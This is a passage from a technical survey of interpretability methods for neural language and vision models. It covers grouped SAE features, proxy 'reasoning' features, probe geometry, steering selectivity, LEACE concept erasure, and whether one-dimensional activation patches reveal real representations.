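For GPT-2, the researchers trained 4,096 groups of six coordinates, with 20 groups active per token, and compared them with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions and active coordinates. For each family of concepts, such as weekdays, they chose the group that best detected the family and tested whether a linear classifier could use its coordinates to identify which member was present. Across ten families, the classifier was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE using up to six features. Those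 features were chosen for detecting the family as a whole, so features chosen to tell its members apart might have narrowed the gap.

Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction from the groups preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6% for ordinary SAEs. Written explanations also predicted the activity of groups less accurately than that of single features, perhaps because one sentence rarely covers everything a group represents.

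In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to image models, using block-sparse featurizers to estimate how many dimensions a visual concept occupies in DINOv3. They gave each block up to 16 coordinates and calculated the stable rank of its values, which is their total squared size divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if the values all lie on one line and 3 if they are spread equally over three directions. The average levelled off at about three, even for blocks with 16 coordinates.

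Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, so calling a block "three-dimensional" is only a summary. The same paper describes a block for curved edges in InceptionV1, an older image model. Three pairs of directions carried 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. If the variance is split equally within each pair, the stable rank is about 3.4, although it takes all six directions to account for 89% of the variance. This block responded to curves at all the orientations for which earlier researchers had found separate InceptionV1 neurons.

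An option that takes less compute is to keep an ordinary SAE and group its features afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, failed to separate colours, days and temperature, because features for the same concept often point in quite different directions. Grouping them by which ones tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, worked better.

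A group of features may form a clear shape yet predict a model's output no better than its best single feature. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on 13 groups of SAE features from Gemma-2-9B whose activations seemed to form a triangle or tetrahedron. In one group, the corners appeared to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. If the features only cover different regions of the shape, the best single feature should predict the model's next-token probabilities as well as the position within the shape does. For five of the 13 groups, the position predicted better on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three random groups showed this advantage in the reported results. Because a position has at least two coordinates and a feature has only one value, the test shows that one feature was not enough for these five groups, but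 not that a triangle or tetrahedron is the right description.

### When a few units return a proxy

Weekdays are easy to label and vary in a regular way, but multi-step reasoning takes many forms, and a search for a few units that represent it may instead find something simpler that usually accompanies it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a sparsity penalty could cause this.

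They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g varies randomly over k − 1 other directions. They give the SAE perfect directions, so that any loss comes from the sparsity penalty. With a penalty of strength λ, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to exactly zero. The cue has all its strength in one coordinate and survives. The varied part spreads the same strength over many small coordinates, most of which disappear.

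For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that every coordinate shrinks by 0.2. The cue keeps 64% of its squared size. The varied part keeps, on average, about half of its squared size if it covers four directions and about 1% if it covers 100. Ma and colleagues prove that the retained share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

Selecting units by mean difference would have the same bias in this model, even without an SAE. The varied part averages to zero along every direction, so if other text lacks both parts, the two sets of averages differ only because of the cue.

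To test real SAEs, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text, in each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. That range includes small effects; in the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

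They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it should not. It had up to ten rounds to find these counterexamples. None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

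This is good evidence that a large difference in activation doesn't identify a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence about whether the models represent reasoning at all because, as the paper acknowledges, reasoning could be spread over many features or encoded nonlinearly. The criteria are also strict, and a persistent search might find counterexamples even for features that most researchers would accept. Running the same procedure on features for a simpler concept, such as French text, would show how often that happens.

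### Turning many values into yes/no questions

One reply to the geometric objection is to ask a yes/no question about each value. Mueller and colleagues did this because a concept with many values may not be one-dimensional. The method works for days of the week on a circle. Monday has a cosine of 1 with its own direction and no other day exceeds 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday. The same test identifies each of the other days along its own direction.

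The reply supports the main result of their experiment. Their full probes succeeded on every question, so the lack of a single matching SAE feature can't be due to the concepts having no direction of their own.

But splitting a concept into yes/no questions doesn't always make it readable from one direction. If the negative, neutral and positive averages lie on a straight line in that order, no linear probe can pick out neutral, because any threshold that includes it also includes one of its neighbours. The same would be true of "exactly 42 characters" if character counts lay on a straight line. For a linear probe to pick out each value, that value has to lie farther than all the others in some direction, as each day of the week does when the days lie on a circle.

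Even when yes/no probes identify every value correctly, they don't show how the values relate to one another. One layer could place the days of the week evenly around a circle, while another places every day equally far from every other day, which requires six dimensions. Seven yes/no probes would be perfectly accurate in both layers, so their accuracy wouldn't reveal whether the days occupy two dimensions or six, or that Tuesday is next to Monday on the circle. Their correlation with the labels would differ between the layers, but it would misleadingly suggest that the days are harder to tell apart on the circle. There, no linear probe's output can correlate with "is it Monday?" at more than 0.58, even though a threshold gives perfect answers, while in six dimensions the correlation can reach 1.

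Much of this structure remains in the probes' weights. On the circle, the probe directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and those for Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90. In the six-dimensional layer, every pair has the same similarity, −0.17. Gurnee and colleagues also used the relationships among probe weights. They trained a probe with a separate weight vector for each of the 150 character counts, and six dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance among those vectors. Researchers who ask yes/no questions therefore lose the geometry only if they never compare the probes' directions.

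Geometry also matters for controlling concepts that take many values. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards six such concepts, including animals, countries and weekdays. It scored the output from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, covering its range of values, reading fluently and following the original instruction. In Gemma-3-1B, subspaces centred on the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59, while the better of two single-direction methods scored 1.04. Random points around the same average scored 1.39, so much of the gain came from the centring.

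For weekdays in Gemma-3-27B, a curve through the seven averages scored 1.93, compared with 1.84 for the best flat subspace and 1.33 for a single direction. But in Llama-3.1-8B, flat subspaces did better than the curve. Asking for weekdays in the prompt scored 1.87 in Gemma and 1.86 in Llama. Each single direction represented "weekday" as a whole, so the benchmark did not test the seven separate directions that yes/no questions would provide.

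## Interventions: whether the recovered dimensions control behaviour

Probes and geometric descriptions can show what information a layer contains, but they cannot show which parts of it the rest of the network uses. Antverg and Belinkov describe this pitfall in studies of individual neurons, where researchers judge a set of neurons by the information it encodes, whether or not the model uses it.

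Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden neurons that makes the difference easy to see. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the output y always equals x. Let x be +1 for past tense and −1 for present. A 1-sparse probe reads tense perfectly from h₁ and equally well from h₃. But changing h₁ never affects the output, because its outgoing weight is zero. The neuron h₂ is always zero, so no probe would select it, yet raising it would move the output twice as fast as raising h₃. Only an intervention can tell the three neurons apart.

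### Changing the highest-ranked neurons

Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k neurons in each of the three neuron rankings from their probing experiments on multilingual BERT, using English, Spanish and French sentences. The linear and Gaussian rankings come from probes, but the mean-difference ranking doesn't need one. BERT could see every word, so it would normally reproduce each one.

An intervention on tense should change the tense of the predicted word and nothing else. Antverg and Belinkov therefore counted the predictions that kept the lemma (the dictionary form) but changed the attribute. For example, changing "makes" to "made" is a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" is not.

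The first intervention set the chosen neurons to zero and revealed little. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 did not change the output. When errors did appear, BERT mostly predicted common words such as "and", or stray punctuation. Reversed rankings sometimes did better than proper ones.

The second intervention moved each chosen neuron towards its average for the other value:

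h_i → h_i + α_i (q_i(past) − q_i(present))

Here q_i is the average activation of neuron i for each tense, and α_i falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron towards 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 mean-difference neurons left 49% of all predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions had the wrong gender but the right lemma. When the same 50 neurons were set to zero, these figures were 1% and 0%.

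The next table shows the share of final-layer predictions that kept the lemma and changed the attribute, at the point where moving more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons moved is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
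| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Across layers and languages, the mean-difference ranking usually achieved the largest share and used the fewest neurons, although it had usually done worse than the others in probing. The Gaussian ranking, which had given the best small sets for probing, generally did worst. The mean-difference neurons also caused more errors of other kinds, so BERT evidently uses some of them for more than one attribute. In another multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as mean difference. In three single-language models, mean difference again did best in most tests.

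Part of the mean-difference ranking's advantage may come from the design of the test. The intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its two averages, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences, so it makes the largest changes for the same k. Steps of up to eight times the difference also push activations well outside their normal range. The experiment is stronger evidence that the best neurons for a probe are not the best ones for changing a word than that any particular ranking is best.

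### Steering one feature and measuring every concept

Mueller and colleagues ran a similar test on SAE features, using their generated sentences with known concepts. For each concept value, such as past tense, they took the feature whose activation correlated best with it. They set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and let the model finish its forward pass. They also added back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that only the steering could change the result. Probes on the final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

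Let Δ_ij be the change in the log-odds of value j when the researchers steer the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|
independence of value i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ji|

Both sums leave out every value of the same concept, because making a sentence more "past" necessarily makes it less "present". Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its effects on other concepts. Independence compares the same intended effect with the effects of other concepts' features on value i. Both scores can exceed 1. A selectivity of 0.29 means the unintended effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended one.

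| Autoencoder | Mean selectivity | Best single feature | Mean independence | Best single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.25–0.31 | 0.52 | 0.23–0.32 | 0.62 |
| Top-K | 0.45–0.84 | 1.01 | 0.43–0.76 | 1.25 |
| SSAE | 0.29–0.50 | 1.29 | 0.37–0.72 | 1.67 |

The ranges cover Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with both weak and strong correlations between concepts in the training data. Steering raised the intended concept, but for every type of SAE, the unintended effects together outweighed the intended one on average.

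Because the scores use sums, many small side effects can produce a low value. If the sum for a tense feature covers all nine values of voice, sentiment and domain, a feature that moved everything equally would score 0.11. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.29 means the average side effect is about 38% of the intended effect. Mueller and colleagues still expected much smaller side effects, because nearly every feature had seemed to respond to only one concept.

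The final-layer probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, but steering at five times a feature's maximum produces activations unlike any they were trained on. The measured side effects may therefore be partly due to probe errors rather than changes in what the model would write.

### Effects that add up without being selective

The side effects may come from interaction, where steering one feature changes what another one does. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately, adding up the two effects, and comparing the total with the effect of steering both in the same forward pass. They used strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. For science and for positive sentiment, the total matched the combined effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE and both models.

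The effects of steering two features can add exactly even when the features are unselective, meaning that each also changes the other's concept. Suppose that steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering the sentiment feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of science by 1. If steering both raises the log-odds of each concept by 3, the effects add exactly, but each feature still affects the other concept half as much as its own.

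Any linear map adds the effects of separate pushes exactly, however thoroughly it mixes the concepts. Additivity therefore rules out interaction as the cause of the side effects, but it can't show that each feature has its own concept. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, to establish that two mechanisms are independent, researchers must compare the model's output before and after an intervention, and can't rely on the mechanisms occupying separate parts of a layer.

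Additivity suggests a remedy. If effects also grow in proportion to strength, steering the science feature by two units and the sentiment feature by minus one would raise science by 3 and leave sentiment unchanged. But controlling one concept this way takes two features, even when one is enough to detect it.

### Features that detect and features that control

The feature that correlates best with a concept in the input may be the wrong one to steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words.

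Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature, while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the likelihood of the listed tokens.

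One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Weak steering had no effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and strong steering produced "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". Steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

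In samples of 100 features per layer from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, few features scored high on both measures. Input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features the last third. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed words in a steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random did not raise it significantly.

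That comparison is somewhat circular because the output score and the success measure use the same word lists. The AxBench benchmark is a fairer test. It combines ratings of how well a response expresses the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it follows the instruction.

| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
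| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered scores with those AxBench reported. Compared with their own rerun, the filtered scores were 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed. The filter identifies features that will steer poorly, but it doesn't supply better ones for the concepts it drops.

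Choosing features by their effect doesn't make them more selective. When Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on the final-layer probe, steering had much larger effects on the target, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Choosing features for their strong effects doesn't exclude those that also affect other concepts.

Steering with more than one feature may help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest correlations were not the best choice. Features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe often steered about as well, which would make sense if the SAE had split one concept among them.

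### Removing one direction to block every linear probe

Researchers can also count the dimensions they must remove before a concept becomes unreadable. For a yes/no concept and linear probes, they need to remove at most one, the difference between the two classes' average activation vectors. *LEACE* gives a method for removing that difference with the smallest possible change to the activations.

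Probes usually learn by minimising a convex loss, such as the log loss of logistic regression. With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. So if the past and present classes have the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every sentence the same answer.

To make the averages equal, let δ be the difference between them, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a yes/no concept, the LEACE formula simplifies to

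r(h) = h − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

The fraction estimates how much of the concept is present in h, taking into account how the neurons vary together, and the formula subtracts that much of δ. In the layer with u₁ = z and u₂ = z + n, z is tense and n is an unrelated nuisance variable. Tense moves both neurons equally, so δ points along (1, 1), but the fraction depends only on u₁. The formula subtracts z from both neurons and leaves (0, n). An ordinary perpendicular projection would leave (−n/2, n/2), which also removes tense but changes the activations more.

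In this layer, a probe can read tense from one neuron, but erasing tense changes two.

To erase part of speech, LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, one fewer than the 18 part-of-speech labels. An older method, INLP, repeatedly trains a probe and removes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common label. A large number of removed dimensions may therefore reflect the method more than the concept.

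The guarantee covers a probe's loss, but not its accuracy or AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose a neuron is always 0 for present-tense sentences, and for past-tense sentences it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the neuron. But a threshold of 0.5 would classify 95% of sentences correctly if the tenses were equally common, and the AUROC would be 0.9.

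### Why the model may use more than the removed direction

The theorem holds for any set of labelled activation vectors, even from a layer whose output the model never uses, so it gives no information about how a model works. Unlike a linear probe, a model's later layers can use nonlinear traces of tense that erasure leaves behind, or recompute the tense from other words.

A concept can still affect a model's behaviour after linear probes can no longer detect it. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, and the accuracy of linear probes for gender fell to chance. A classifier that predicts professions from the same vectors had been better at recognising women in professions with more women, and erasure reduced this correlation from 0.867 to 0.392. Some correlation probably remains because erasure makes the average vectors for women and men equal overall but not within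 each profession, so the vectors of male and female nurses can still differ on average.

Erasing a concept can still provide evidence about whether the model uses it, if the researcher then runs the rest of the model and measures what changes. When *LEACE* removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, it did little harm to word prediction before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Probes decode part of speech best from earlier layers, so the information is not easiest to decode where it matters most for prediction. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so the effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part of speech.

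If a concept is erased from only one layer, later layers can restore it. To prevent this, *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser to each layer in turn, using activations that earlier erasers have changed. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly readable information about part of speech.

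How heavily the model relies on that information is less certain. SAL, another eraser that blocks linear probes, raised the loss to 3.24, presumably because it did more damage to other features. LEACE makes the smallest change that blocks linear probes, but it also removes anything else that lies along δ. If most past-tense sentences in the data are fantasy stories, δ includes some of the difference between fantasy and other text, and removing that may also raise the loss.

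*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept by steering is a special case of the erasure method LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. Otherwise, a steering vector that deletes a concept may change the activations more than necessary.

### Patches that work through dormant directions

A more precise intervention replaces only the activation's position along one direction, leaving everything else as it was. Let v be a direction of length one, and let h_A and h_B be the activations for two sentences. Patching from A into B gives

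h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues show that even if the model then treats B as though it had A's tense, v may not be where the model represents tense.

In their three-neuron network, let input A be x = 5, with h = (5, 0, 5), and input B be x = 1, with h = (1, 0, 1). Patching h₁ from A into B doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁. Patching h₂ doesn't change it either, because h₂ is zero for both inputs. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between those two directions, gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2h₂ + h₃ = 5, which matches A's. The patch succeeds without changing h₃, the neuron that normally carries the signal. The difference in h₁ between the inputs determines the size of the patch, which then changes the output through h₂, a normally dormant neuron.

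Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had traced a signal passed between attention heads about whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant contribution from the nonlinear block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that block's 3,072 neurons so that patching along it would reverse the signal. They ran the same test on the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

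| What the researchers patched | Nonlinear block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The block's output weights discard at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions, and most of the patch's effect depended on those dimensions. Patching the entire block slightly strengthened the correct answer. One dimension does seem to carry the signal in the residual stream, where all three patches worked and the trained direction closely matched the one to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

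In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling the first result an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a good explanation can fail the test. In the three-neuron network, removing the ignored part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shortened direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

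That calculation depends on leaving the direction shortened. When rescaled to length one, the direction restores the output to 5, but so does the corresponding remainder of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish them using a single output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this small network, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix neurons inside the block with the residual stream that bypasses it.

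Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the nonlinear block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. A preference can shrink by half without changing behaviour, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so three patches of this size would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The objection that the direction merely overfits seems right for that experiment, but it applies less to the one on names, where the test sentences used different names and templates from those in training.

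The two groups agree on most of the measurements. In the reply's experiments, a direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for a direction in the nonlinear block. The groups disagree about whether the block contains a real but hidden representation. One could describe the block as having two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect such directions in every nonlinear block between two communicating components. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if training had stored the signal there.

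Patching a layer's activation along one direction can control a model's behaviour even when the layer's own activations have almost no influence on that behaviour. Replacing the layer's whole activation is an easy way to check for this. If that changes behaviour much less than the one-dimensional patch does, the patch has probably created a combination of activations that the layer doesn't normally produce.
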